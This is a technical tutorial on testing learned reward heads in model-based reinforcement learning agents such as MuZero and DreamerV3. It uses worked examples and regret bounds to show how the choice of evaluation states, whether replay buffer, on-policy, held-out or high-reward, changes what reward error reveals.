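# Testing a learned reward head on visited, held-out and off-policy states

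## Reward heads and the states on which they can be tested

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as a position in a game or the pose of a robot. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state and outputs a number, the reward r. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, often with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is usually a little below 1. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

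Some agents plan or practise inside a learned model of the environment. They receive no real reward there, so they also learn to predict it, using a part of the network called the reward head. The reward head takes a state or, more often, a latent state (the network's internal summary of a situation), sometimes together with an action, and estimates the immediate reward. A value function instead estimates the discounted return from that point on.

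We can test a reward head by comparing its predictions with the true rewards and averaging the difference, but the average depends on which states we include.

### How the head learns

The reward head is trained on transitions, each of which contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The observed reward r is the target, so training is ordinary supervised learning. The simplest loss is the squared error (r̂ − r)², where r̂ is the prediction. Squared error works poorly when rewards vary widely in size, because a few large ones dominate the updates. Two of the best-known agents with reward heads use classification instead.

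*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of these, MuZero. For Atari games, MuZero compresses each reward with a function close to a square root and represents the result as weights on 601 whole-number bins, from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. The head outputs a probability for every bin and is trained with a cross-entropy loss to match the target weights. To predict a reward, MuZero averages the bin values, weighted by their probabilities, and undoes the compression.

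The other agent is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Its reward head uses bins in the reward's own units, with exponentially growing gaps between them, so there is no compression to undo. The loss depends only on the bins' probabilities, not their values, which keeps a huge reward from producing a huge update. The head's output weights start at zero because a randomly initialised head can predict large rewards that do not exist and delay early learning.

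When rewards are random, the order of averaging and decompressing changes what a perfectly fitted head outputs. If a state gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, DreamerV3's scheme outputs the mean, 50. MuZero's scheme averages the compressed values, 0 and about 9.15, and decompresses the result to roughly 30, so the head underestimates the mean reward by about 20 even though it fits its targets exactly. When rewards are deterministic, the two schemes give the same output.

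### Where the head sits in MuZero and Dreamer

MuZero uses three learned functions. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and outputs the next hidden state and a reward; this reward output is the reward head. A prediction function computes a policy and a value from each hidden state. The hidden state does not have to match the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached", so only the reward, policy and value predictions connect it to anything outside the network.

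In training, MuZero unrolls its model for five steps along the actions the agent took in a stored sequence and compares the predicted reward at each step with the observed one. It adds losses for value and policy and trains everything jointly. MuZero omits the reward loss for board games, which have no intermediate rewards.

The planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences from the current position. When one simulated path ends at depth l, the search estimates its return as

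r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹r̂ₗ + γˡv,

where the r̂ terms come from the reward head and v is the predicted value of the last hidden state. Schrittwieser and colleagues average these estimates for each action and steer later simulations towards the actions with high averages, weighted by the learned policy. An overestimated reward on one branch therefore attracts more search to that branch.

DreamerV3's latent state combines a recurrent part, which summarises the past, including the previous action, with a part that an encoder computes from the current observation. The reward head is a small network that takes both parts as input. To train the policy network (the actor), DreamerV3 starts from a replayed state and runs the model forward for about 15 steps without new observations, while the actor chooses the actions. The reward head predicts the reward at each step, and a value network (the critic)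 estimates the return beyond the last step. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions whose returns exceed the critic's predictions. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples actions from the actor without looking ahead, so its reward head affects behaviour only through training, whereas MuZero uses its reward head at every move.

The newer Dreamer 4 depends even more on its reward head. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train the whole agent from a fixed dataset. The reward head first learns from the rewards recorded in that dataset. It then scores the imagined rollouts used to improve the policy, and no interaction with the environment corrects those scores during this training.

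The architectures also differ in which state they pair with each reward. MuZero pairs a reward with the action and the hidden state before it, while DreamerV3 pairs it with the latent state that follows the action. A tester who misaligns rewards and states by one step will measure an error caused by the misalignment rather than by the head.

### Six kinds of test state

The sets of states available for testing a reward head differ in which policy chose the actions and in whether the head has already trained on them. On-policy states are those the current policy visits when it acts in the environment. Off-policy states are those that any other policy reaches, including older or later versions of the same agent.

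| States | Who chose the actions | Has the head trained on them? | Source of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | Successive past versions of the agent | Yes, to varying degrees | The stored record |
| Fresh on-policy rollouts | The current policy | Not yet | The environment |
| Held-out trajectories | Usually the same policies as in the training data | No | The stored record |
| Exploration data | A random or novelty-seeking policy | Only if the agent explores this way in training | The environment |
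| Other policies' data | A separate agent, a person, or another version of the agent | Usually not | The environment or a record |
| Imagined states | The policy or planner, inside the model | Depends on the architecture | None directly |

The replay buffer is the most convenient of these and the easiest to misread. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes it as typically a first-in, first-out store of transitions from which the agent draws its training batches. Its contents come from many policies. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines the age of a transition as the number of training updates since the agent collected it. With a common setting of a million transitions and one update per four steps, the oldest policy in the buffer is 250,000 updates old. The paper treats age as only a loose guide to how far the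 data are from the current policy, since a policy can cycle back to earlier behaviour. A buffer may also never overflow. DreamerV3's holds five million steps, and the Atari100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 decisions, so the agent's clumsy early play stays in the buffer until training ends. The current policy may therefore contribute little to an average over the buffer.

Error on the replay buffer does not measure generalisation, because the buffer is the training set. The amount of training on each stored step varies widely. DreamerV3 trains on each collected step about 32 times on average on the full Atari benchmark, and about 128 times on Atari100k. Standard MuZero draws 0.1 samples per stored state, each unrolled for five steps, so a good share of its buffer never enters the loss directly, although those states have near-copies from the same episode that do. The sampling rule also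 matters. In Atari, MuZero favours states where its search value differed most from the observed return, so its training distribution differs from the distribution of states in the buffer.

Fresh on-policy rollouts give a more easily interpreted measure of how well the head does on the states the agent now visits. But the policy that generates them needs to be specified. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) distinguish MuZero's raw policy network from its behaviour policy, which runs the search before choosing an action, and the two can visit different states. MuZero also samples its moves less randomly as training goes on, so a rollout with late-training settings visits a narrower range of states than one with early settings.

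Held-out trajectories are whole episodes that the tester keeps out of training. If they come from the same policies as the training data, they test the head on new episodes of familiar behaviour but not on unfamiliar behaviour. Exploration data cover a wider range of behaviour, though the agent may already collect such data during normal training. For example, the agent in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) trains with intrinsic motivation, an internal bonus for exploring.

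Data from a separately trained policy can test a reward head on states that the agent's own policy may avoid. An agent's policy and its model are trained together, so the policy may keep to regions where the model happens to work. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) drive each learned model with an outside controller for this reason in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. The same reasoning applies to reward heads.

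Planners and actors use the reward head on imagined states, which are the difficult case. DreamerV3 trains its head on latent states computed partly from a real observation, then applies it to latent states that the model predicted without one. For an agent of this type, *Perception into Imagination* (2026) adds a second reward loss on the predicted states and blocks that loss's gradient so that it updates only the head. MuZero already trains its head on some predicted states by unrolling its model for five steps, but only along actions that the agent took, and its search also tries others.

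An imagined state has no true reward of its own. A tester can make one by running the same actions in the real environment from the same starting point and pairing the steps. The resulting error then has two sources, which *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates with a bound. Let z be the latent state that matches the real situation and ẑ the imagined one. The error in the predicted reward is at most

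L·‖ẑ − z‖ + ε.

Here ε is the head's worst error on correct latent states, and L limits how fast its output can change with its input. Even a head with ε = 0 can give wrong rewards late in a rollout, because the predicted states it receives are wrong. In the paper's bound on the return, the head's own error grows linearly with the planning horizon, while the effect of errors in the predicted states can grow with the square of the horizon.

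### Reward error and signed error

Let D be the evaluation distribution, meaning the distribution of states and actions over which the test averages. The signed error at one state and action is r̂(s, a) − r(s, a), so a positive value is an overestimate. The reward error over D is the average of its absolute value:

reward error = E_D |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)|.

The predicted and true rewards should both be in the environment's own units, after any compression is undone. Averaging the signed error as well shows whether the head tends to predict too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a head that is 1 too high on half the states and 1 too low on the rest has an average signed error of 0 and an average absolute error of 1. If rewards are random, r(s, a) should be the expected reward, since even a perfect prediction of the mean differs from individual sampled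 rewards.

Neither quantity is defined until D is specified. Theoretical work often avoids choosing D by taking the worst error over all states and actions. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that reward errors no larger than ε everywhere can change a policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is about 333ε at DreamerV3's discount of 0.997. Nobody can check every state of a large environment, so their experiments use the mean squared error on a fixed held-out set instead. This is reasonable, but it loses the guarantee for policies that visit other states, so the choice of D matters for regret, the return lost by not following the best policy.

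### Semantic drift

Semantic drift means that a reward head's output no longer represents the environment's reward, even if the agent still performs well. Semantic drift differs from inaccuracy.

Timor and colleagues show that for REINFORCE, a basic method of policy training, independent reward noise with mean zero leaves the expected update unchanged. The noise adds variance, but this shrinks with more rollouts. A systematic bias generally pushes the updates in a wrong direction if its total along a trajectory depends on the policy, and more rollouts do not help. The theorem fits a trained network only loosely, because a network repeats the same mistake each time the same state comes up. Still, it explains why the pattern of a reward head's errors can matter more than their size. For example, a head that overestimates every reward by exactly 1, in episodes of fixed length, has a large reward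 error but ranks policies correctly, because it gives every policy the same bonus.

Conversely, a head can have almost no error on familiar states and still compute something other than the reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for putting a parcel on a counter, and a lamp lights up whenever it does. A head that responds only to the lamp predicts the reward correctly on every state the robot has visited. But if someone switches the lamp on by hand, the head predicts a reward for an empty counter. More data of the same kind would never expose this error, because in that data the lamp is lit exactly when the robot has earned the reward.

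Drift can also occur in the literal sense of a change over time. The head's input is a representation that other losses also shape, and if those losses change the representation while the head stays fixed, the old mapping no longer fits. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues account for this by freezing the main network by default while the policy trains in imagination. They note that anyone who trains the full network at that stage must keep the reward loss on to preserve the head's function.

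An agent's good play is weak evidence that its reward head is accurate. Once trained, a DreamerV3 agent chooses actions using only its actor, so replacing the reward head's output with random numbers would not change its actions. The random rewards would affect behavior only if training resumed or another policy learned from them.

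## A three-room example of what an average error hides

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. It enters room A, B or C, collects the room's reward, and the episode ends. Earlier versions of the agent nearly always entered A, so A makes up 98% of the replay buffer, with 1% each for B and C. The reward head fits A exactly but has learned little from the rare rooms:

| Room | True reward | Share of buffer | Predicted reward | Signed error |
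|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 98% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1% | 0.9 | +0.9 |

The reward error over the buffer is 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.017, which looks excellent for rewards between 0 and 1. Weighting the rooms equally gives 0.567, about 33 times as much. The average signed error over the buffer is only 0.001, because the underestimate of B and the overestimate of C almost cancel.

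A policy that maximises predicted reward enters C. It earns 0 when it could have earned 1.0, so its regret is 1.0, the largest possible here. The on-policy error is 0.9 because C has 100% of the weight under the policy, compared with 1% in the buffer.

### After new data correct room C

The agent now follows this policy and keeps training. Every visit to C adds a reward of 0 to the buffer, and the prediction for C falls. The agent stops entering C once the prediction drops below A's 0.6, but the new transitions stay in the buffer, and further training on them can lower the prediction to 0.

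The policy then enters A, where the head is exactly right. The on-policy error is zero, but the regret is 0.4, because the true reward in B is 1.0 and the head still predicts 0.2. Collecting more on-policy rollouts will never reveal the error in B.

Measuring the error on the buffer is little better, because B makes up at most 1% of the buffer and the error is therefore at most 0.008. More training on the few B transitions could correct the head, but in a first-in, first-out buffer new visits to A eventually push them out. The buffer error is then also zero, and the regret is still 0.4.

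Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study this kind of trap. A bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. A greedy learner always picks the arm that looks best on the data so far. Slivkins and colleagues define a decoy as a false reward function that rates a suboptimal arm highest and gives that arm's reward correctly. The corrected head is a decoy because it rates A highest and gives A's reward correctly, but B is better. They prove that if the learner's set of candidate reward functions includes a decoy, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each arm has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of picking the decoy's highest-rated arm forever. The result also covers learning over whole episodes, as long as the set of candidate models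 is finite.

### The reverse pattern

Testing on exploration data does not remove the problem. In this example, the exploration data contain rooms A, B and C in shares of 1%, 49% and 50%. A second reward head is exact for B and C but predicts 1.1 for A, whose true reward is 0.6. Its exploration error is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, less than a third of the first head's buffer error.

The policy enters A because 1.1 is higher than B's 1.0. Its on-policy error is 0.5, a hundred times the exploration error, and its regret is 0.4.

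The regret is the same as the first head's after its correction, but here a single on-policy rollout exposes the error. If the agent keeps training, its visits to A lower A's predicted reward, and once that prediction falls below 1.0, the policy moves to B and the regret disappears.

### A bound on regret

The same reasoning works for long episodes once we can say how much time a policy spends in each state. The occupancy distribution of a policy π is the share of discounted time that it spends in each state and action:

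d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected return J(π) is the average true reward over d_π, divided by 1 − γ. Using the predicted reward instead gives the predicted return Ĵ(π). Using the same d_π for both assumes the agent knows the environment's dynamics exactly. A learned dynamics model would add its own errors on imagined states.

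Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the policy that maximises predicted return. Adding and subtracting the predicted returns splits the regret into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher predicted return than π̂. Dropping it leaves

regret ≤ (U + O) / (1 − γ),

where U is the mean underestimate, r − r̂, under the best policy's occupancy and O is the mean overestimate, r̂ − r, under the chosen policy's occupancy. In the three-room example an episode has one step, so γ is 0 and the bound is just U + O:

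| | First head | After C is corrected | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room chosen | C | A | A |
| U, underestimate of B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| O, overestimate of the chosen room | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bound, U + O | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Actual regret | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The gap between the bound and the regret is the middle bracket, which is the chosen room's predicted reward minus B's. For the first head, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

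Only two policies appear in the bound, so errors in states that neither of them visits do not affect it. The bound also depends on the signs of the errors. If a head overestimates every reward by 1, U and O cancel and the bound is zero, whereas absolute errors would give a bound of 2.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) derive the same split in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, with errors in estimated values instead of rewards. They consider the error under the chosen policy harder to control, because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. Suppose every room's estimate is right on average but noisy. The expected value of U is then zero, because the best policy does not depend on the noise. Maximising, however, favours rooms whose estimates the noise raised, so the chosen policy does depend on it. The effect is worst for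 rooms with few samples, whose estimates are noisiest.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a related bound that does not require knowing which policy the agent will choose. For one-step choices, the bound is the best true reward minus the highest predicted reward, plus the largest overestimate of any option. For the first head this is (1.0 − 0.9) + 0.9 = 1.0, which equals the regret. The bound also equals the regret in the other two cases, because the chosen room always has the largest overestimate or ties for it.

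This bound shows why overestimates are dangerous when the data are fixed. One good option with a fair score keeps the first part small, but the second part is small only if no option has a large overestimate. In an example from Buckman and colleagues, an agent has 1,000 actions that pay either 0 or 1. One pays 1 with probability 0.99 and the others with probability 0.01. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each of the others. At least one bad action almost certainly paid 1 on its only trial, which gives it a perfect average, while the good action almost certainly paid 0 at least once. Choosing the highest average therefore nearly always picks a bad action, with a regret of 0.98. Yet the expected reward error over this dataset is only about 0.0025.

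### Carrying an error from one distribution to another

A tester usually measures average reward error over a convenient distribution D and wants to know what it implies for a policy. The link is the density ratio, which is how often the policy visits a state-action pair divided by how often that pair occurs under D. If this ratio is at most K everywhere, the average error under the policy is at most K times the average error under D, because each error's weight grows by at most a factor of K.

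The first head's policy always enters C, which makes up 1% of the buffer, so K = 1/0.01 = 100. The buffer error of 0.017 therefore guarantees only that the on-policy error is at most 1.7. The actual on-policy error is 0.9, and the other 0.8 in the bound comes from the error at B, which the policy never enters. For the second head, K is again 100 and all the error is at A, so the bound of 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 equals the actual on-policy error.

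Combining this with the regret bound gives

regret ≤ (K* + K̂) · ε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the reward error over D, and K* and K̂ are the largest density ratios for the best and the chosen policy. With both at 100, a buffer error of 0.017 bounds the regret by 3.4, which is useless when regret cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the buffer error would have to be 0.0005 or less. If D never includes something that one of the policies does, the ratio is infinite and no measured error gives a guarantee.

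After C is corrected, the policy enters A, which makes up most of the buffer. K̂ is therefore close to 1, and a low buffer error implies a low on-policy error. But K* is still at least 100, and all of the regret comes from B.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same ratios for errors in learned dynamics, with the costs known. Their bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ), since a wrong transition also changes what happens afterwards, whereas a wrong reward affects only its own step. (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, need a similar constant for the regret bound of EPIC, their distance between reward functions.)

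Ross and Bagnell point out that K̂ is unknown before the policy is trained and is likely to be large. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate costs, and minimising predicted cost then leads the policy to those places. When the policy isn't known in advance, a uniform training distribution is often the safest. In the three rooms, this reduces K to 3. In general, though, K can be as large as the number of state-action pairs, so a uniform average guarantees little in a large environment.

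### Why overestimates tend to disappear and underestimates persist

The first head began with two errors of similar size, and ordinary training removed only one of them. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this kind of correction corrective feedback in *DisCor*. An agent that acts on its predictions picks the actions whose predictions are too high, observes their actual rewards and trains on them. An underestimate instead leads the agent away from the data that would correct it.

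Corrective feedback depends on true targets. A reward head has them, but a value function often trains on its own estimate for the next state, so visiting a state can move its prediction toward another wrong number. Kumar and colleagues compared the two cases in small experiments. With true targets, error fell in the states the policy visited most often, until training converged after about 25 iterations. With self-generated targets, error in the states the policy visited grew for long stretches of training. Visiting states may therefore correct an agent's reward head but not its value function. But Kumar and colleagues average the error over the current policy's own states, so their measure would be zero for the corrected head in room A.

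When rewards are noisy, the asymmetry biases even simple averages. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a learner favours arms with high averages, each arm's average is too low in expectation, under mild conditions. This happens because a lucky arm gets more samples, which bring its average back towards the truth, while an unlucky arm gets too few to correct its low average. For example, suppose two arms each give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If a greedy learner tries both once and then gives its third trial to the leader, the expected average of each arm is 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

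Some of the estimates a tester looks at can still be too high. The 2019 paper *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* shows that the bias can go either way. Favouring arms with high averages during sampling biases the averages downwards, but choosing an arm afterwards because it looks good biases its average upwards. The estimate for the room a policy has just chosen is selected in this second way.

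*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) shows the asymmetry in a small environment where the agent either stops with a reward of 0 or moves on to a state with eight noisy actions. The paper compares standard Q-learning, which tends to overestimate action values, with Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate them. When the noisy actions had an average reward below 0, overestimation slowed learning, but every method eventually found the best policy. When their average reward was above 0, Double Q-learning settled on the wrong policy. These errors were in value estimates rather than a reward head, but they affected the choice of data in the same way.

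The problem arises because the agent sees only the rewards of the actions it takes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that if every option's reward were visible in each round, the greedy strategy would be ordinary supervised learning. In the three-room example, the agent would then see B's reward of 1.0 while standing in A and correct its underestimate.

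People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the hot stove effect, in which a bad first impression leads them to avoid something and avoiding it keeps them from correcting the impression. The effect doesn't always occur. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave people misleading early evidence about two identical options, and found a lasting bias when the aim was to avoid losses but not when it was to win rewards.

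### What weakens the asymmetry

The most direct remedy is to explore. Suppose the agent enters a random room in 10% of episodes. It then visits B about once in 30 episodes and keeps collecting evidence that B's reward is 1.0. This works less well when the good state is hard to reach. If B lay behind 20 correct choices between two doors, purely random choices would reach it about once in a million attempts. Exploration is not always enough even in small problems. The Double Q-learning agent that settled on the wrong policy was taking random actions 10% of the time. Nie and colleagues found that a method favouring less-tried arms was less biased than the greedy one. The bias in its estimate of the best arm soon vanished, though it could continue to underestimate inferior arms.

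The head must also learn from the exploration data. Ross and Bagnell warn that a model that cannot fit all the data may fit these poorly if they are a small share of the total. Their method draws half of each new batch from a fixed exploration distribution and half from the current policy. This removes K̂ from their bound, because the policy's own data reveal the errors that draw it to particular states, but K* remains. No method is guaranteed to match a policy that spends its time in states the agent has rarely visited. In their simulated helicopter tasks, an older method that used expert demonstrations only in the first round improved at first and then stalled, which they attribute to the lack of exploration data afterwards.

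Generalisation between states can correct the prediction for B without a visit to B. Suppose the head can represent only reward functions in which A and B add up to 1.6. Once it learns that A's reward is 0.6, it must predict 1.0 for B. Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy learning reliably succeeds only under a similar condition, in which knowing the true reward of any inferior arm is enough to show that the arm is inferior. Few of the standard problems they examine meet this condition. Greedy learning can succeed when rewards are linear in known features and the situations are diverse enough, but it fails in almost all cases when the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. Generalisation in a neural network can also do harm. If the network represents B and C similarly, visits that lower its prediction for C may also lower its prediction for B.

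An underestimate also matters less when there are many good options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that with enough arms, a greedy learner explores without any added exploration mechanism, because it drops disappointing arms and moves on to others. It also reports that such a learner can beat a standard exploring algorithm. If the building had fifty rooms with rewards of about 1.0, wrongly avoiding one of them would barely reduce the total reward.

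Real agents do not maximise predicted return exactly. If a policy falls short of the highest predicted return by δ, the regret bound grows by δ. But falling short can also help the agent learn. Suppose the agent picks each room with probability proportional to exp(r̂/0.2). After C is corrected, it enters A 84% of the time, B 11% and C 4%. The visits to B can then correct the underestimate, after which the agent enters B 88% of the time and its regret falls from about 0.38 to 0.05.

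Other policies avoid high predictions on purpose. When an agent such as Dreamer 4 has only a fixed dataset, overestimates also persist. Jin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each estimate that is at least as large as its likely error. The regret then depends only on the penalties along the best policy's path. In the three rooms, a penalty of 0.9 on both B and C lowers the first head's predictions to −0.7 and 0, so the agent goes to A without trying C. This avoids the regret of 1.0, but the penalty makes B look even worse, and the regret of 0.4 remains.

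## Five visual world models on shared data and on unseen high-reward states

In the three-room example, a low average error went with a high regret. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) measured how reward error relates to performance in working agents. It compared five kinds of world model, or learned model of the environment, on seven simulated control tasks. The models are dated (one is PlaNet, a predecessor of DreamerV3), but the study is still useful because it examines reward predictions on three sets of states.

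### The models, the planner and the data

All five models receive small camera images and predict the rewards of a planned sequence of actions. The simplest predicts only rewards, while the other four also predict future images. These four differ in whether they step forward in time through images or latent states, and in whether the reward head takes a predicted image or a latent state as input. An "image–latent" model, for example, steps forward through images and predicts reward from a latent state.

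Each agent plans with the cross-entropy method (CEM) and has no policy network. CEM samples 128 sequences of 12 actions, keeps the 12 sequences with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds.

The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite and include making a cheetah run, balancing a pole on a cart and catching a ball in a cup. An episode has 1,000 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum score is 1,000. The agents repeat every action for four steps, so the models predict rewards between 0 and 4.

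In the online setting, each model collects its own data over 1,000 episodes, or 250,000 decisions. In the offline setting, all five models train on the same 1.25 million samples per task and are tested on another 125,000. Babaeizadeh and colleagues pooled both sets from the online trajectories of every model. The test set therefore covers a mixture of agents' behaviour, but may not cover what a newly trained model's planner will do.

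### Reward error on the shared test set

For each task, Babaeizadeh and colleagues correlated each model's median reward error over the test trajectories with the model's score. If more accurate models score higher, the correlation should be negative. It was −0.98 on cheetah_run, −0.62 on reacher_easy, −0.61 on walker_walk, −0.53 on cartpole_swingup, −0.47 on finger_spin, +0.58 on ball_in_cup_catch and +0.86 on cartpole_balance.

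The paper calls this a strong correlation and concludes that, given the same data, models that fit better also perform better. This overstates the evidence, because two of the seven correlations are positive and each of the seven is computed from only five models. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only the correlation for cheetah_run does.

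Babaeizadeh and colleagues warn that the correlation can mislead when every model is close to the maximum score, as on ball_in_cup_catch, where scores range from 910 to 996. The same warning applies to reacher_easy, where scores range from 981 to 999, but the correlation there has the expected sign.

The two extreme cases look like this:

| Model | Error, cheetah_run | Score, cheetah_run | Error, cartpole_balance | Score, cartpole_balance |
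|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.227 | 217 | 0.169 | 415 |
| Image–image | 0.043 | 503 | 0.218 | 979 |
| Image–latent | 0.047 | 490 | 0.231 | 924 |
| Latent–latent | 0.078 | 502 | 0.141 | 544 |
| Latent–image | 0.202 | 282 | 0.165 | 411 |

Even the −0.98 comes mostly from a gap between two groups. Three models have errors below 0.08 and score about 500, while the other two have errors above 0.2 and score below 300. Among the three good models, latent–latent has nearly twice the error of image–image but the same score. On this task, test-set error distinguishes good models from bad ones but does not rank the good ones.

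On cartpole_balance, the two least accurate models score above 900 and the most accurate one scores 544. The paper gives no specific reason, but the mix of test data may explain it. Four of the five models averaged below 600 on this task at the end of online training, so much of the test set probably shows poor balancing. Accurate reward predictions for a falling pole are of little use to a planner that keeps the pole upright.

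The measures also miss some failures. A median does not depend on the size of the errors on the worst-predicted trajectories, which may be the ones a planner exploits. The score is the 90th percentile of 100 episodes, so it describes an agent's good episodes rather than its typical ones. The error also includes the effect of wrong dynamics, as it does on any imagined state.

Perfect reward predictions would not guarantee a high score either. In the study, an agent that plans with the real simulator, and so has no reward error, scored 85 on reacher_easy, while the learned models scored between 480 and 801 online. Rewards on this task are sparse, and the planner looks only 12 actions ahead. When an accurate model predicts no reward for any of the action sequences, the planner has no basis for choosing among them, whereas a learned model's errors may at least make the arm move.

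### Reward error in the online setting

Babaeizadeh and colleagues also correlated reward error with score in the online setting. They trained the image–image model at six sizes and the latent–latent model at nine, then compared the sizes within each model, expecting smaller ones to predict less accurately.

| Task | Offline, five models | Online, image–image sizes | Online, latent–latent sizes |
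|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah_run | −0.98 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| cartpole_swingup | −0.53 | −0.69 | 0.72 |
| cartpole_balance | 0.86 | −0.85 | 0.93 |
| walker_walk | −0.61 | 0.94 | −0.84 |
| reacher_easy | −0.62 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| finger_spin | −0.47 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| ball_in_cup_catch | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Ten of the fourteen online correlations are positive, so on most tasks the less accurate models tended to score higher. If each size counts as one point, five positive and two negative correlations pass the 5% threshold (about 0.81 for six sizes and 0.67 for nine). The two families have opposite signs on cartpole_balance and walker_walk. The 0.75 correlation on ball_in_cup_catch means little because the latent–latent models all scored close to 997 there.

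Each agent's online reward error is probably an average over a different set of states, which makes these results less worrying than if the states were the same. The paper does not specify which data it used for these errors, but a caption describes the matching image errors as medians "during training", which suggests that the errors come from data that each agent collected itself.

That alone could produce a positive correlation. An agent that never catches the ball sees only rewards of zero, and a head that always outputs zero is then perfectly accurate. An agent that does catch it is likely to have a higher score, but also a higher error, because its head has to predict when the reward will start. The agents' data did differ in this way on cheetah_run, where the image–image and latent–latent agents reached states with higher rewards than the reward-only agent did.

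Babaeizadeh and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which a model that fits the observed states closely and underestimates the rest keeps the planner among familiar states, much as the corrected head kept the agent in room A. Both explanations are plausible, and the correlations cannot distinguish between them. Testing all the agents on the same set of states would at least remove the effect of their different data.

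Image error was more consistently related to score. The correlation was negative in 13 of the 14 cases, although several values were close to zero, and the paper reports this as a main finding. This may be partly because an agent stuck in unrewarding states must still predict a whole image, so it cannot reach a low image error by always giving the same answer.

The models also rank differently online and offline. On walker_walk, the latent–latent model scored 645 online and the image–latent model 251. After offline training on the shared data, the image–latent model led with 731, against 552 for the latent–latent model. The paper attributes such reversals to exploration, since a model that fits a dataset well may still be bad at collecting one. Exploration is probably part of the reason, but the offline models also had five times as much training data.

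### Training on low rewards and testing on high ones

In an appendix, Babaeizadeh and colleagues report a harder test on cheetah_run. They trained the models only on low-reward states and tested them on trajectories that also reached high rewards. They plotted predicted against true reward for each model but gave no summary numbers.

The image–image and latent–latent models had the best scores on cheetah_run after training on the shared data. In this test, both were pessimistic, rarely predicting more than the true reward. The latent–image model extrapolated well to the high rewards but had scored only 282. The paper suggests this was probably because its predictions were too optimistic. The reward-only model had large errors in this test and also had a low score.

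The evidence linking optimism to poor control is weaker than it looks. The scores come from networks trained on the shared data, while the plots come from networks of the same design trained only on low rewards. The paper reports no scores for the networks in the plots. On the shared test set, the latent–image model had almost five times the error of the image–image model, so ordinary inaccuracy could explain its low score.

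The test still shows why the choice of states matters. In the regret bound from the three-room example, U is the underestimate along the best policy's path and O is the overestimate along the chosen policy's path. The best policy for the cheetah runs fast and collects high rewards. If all the data come from slow agents, a test on high-reward states can measure U but a test on held-out episodes cannot, because those episodes contain no fast running.

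But testing on high-reward states does not measure O. The planner may choose low-reward states whose reward the head overestimates, and a test set of excellent running excludes those states. Suppose a head outputs the maximum reward of 4 everywhere. It is nearly exact on the best states but useless for planning, because every action sequence gets the same total. A tester who used only the unseen high-reward states would prefer this head to a conservative one that ranks actions correctly.

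A pessimistic reward head can still rank action sequences correctly. If it halves every reward, for example, its errors are largest on the best states, but the ranking stays the same. Pessimism does harm when the head underestimates unfamiliar rewards so much more than familiar ones that it scores slow running above fast running. Checking whether predictions rise with the true reward therefore helps, in addition to measuring how far off they are.

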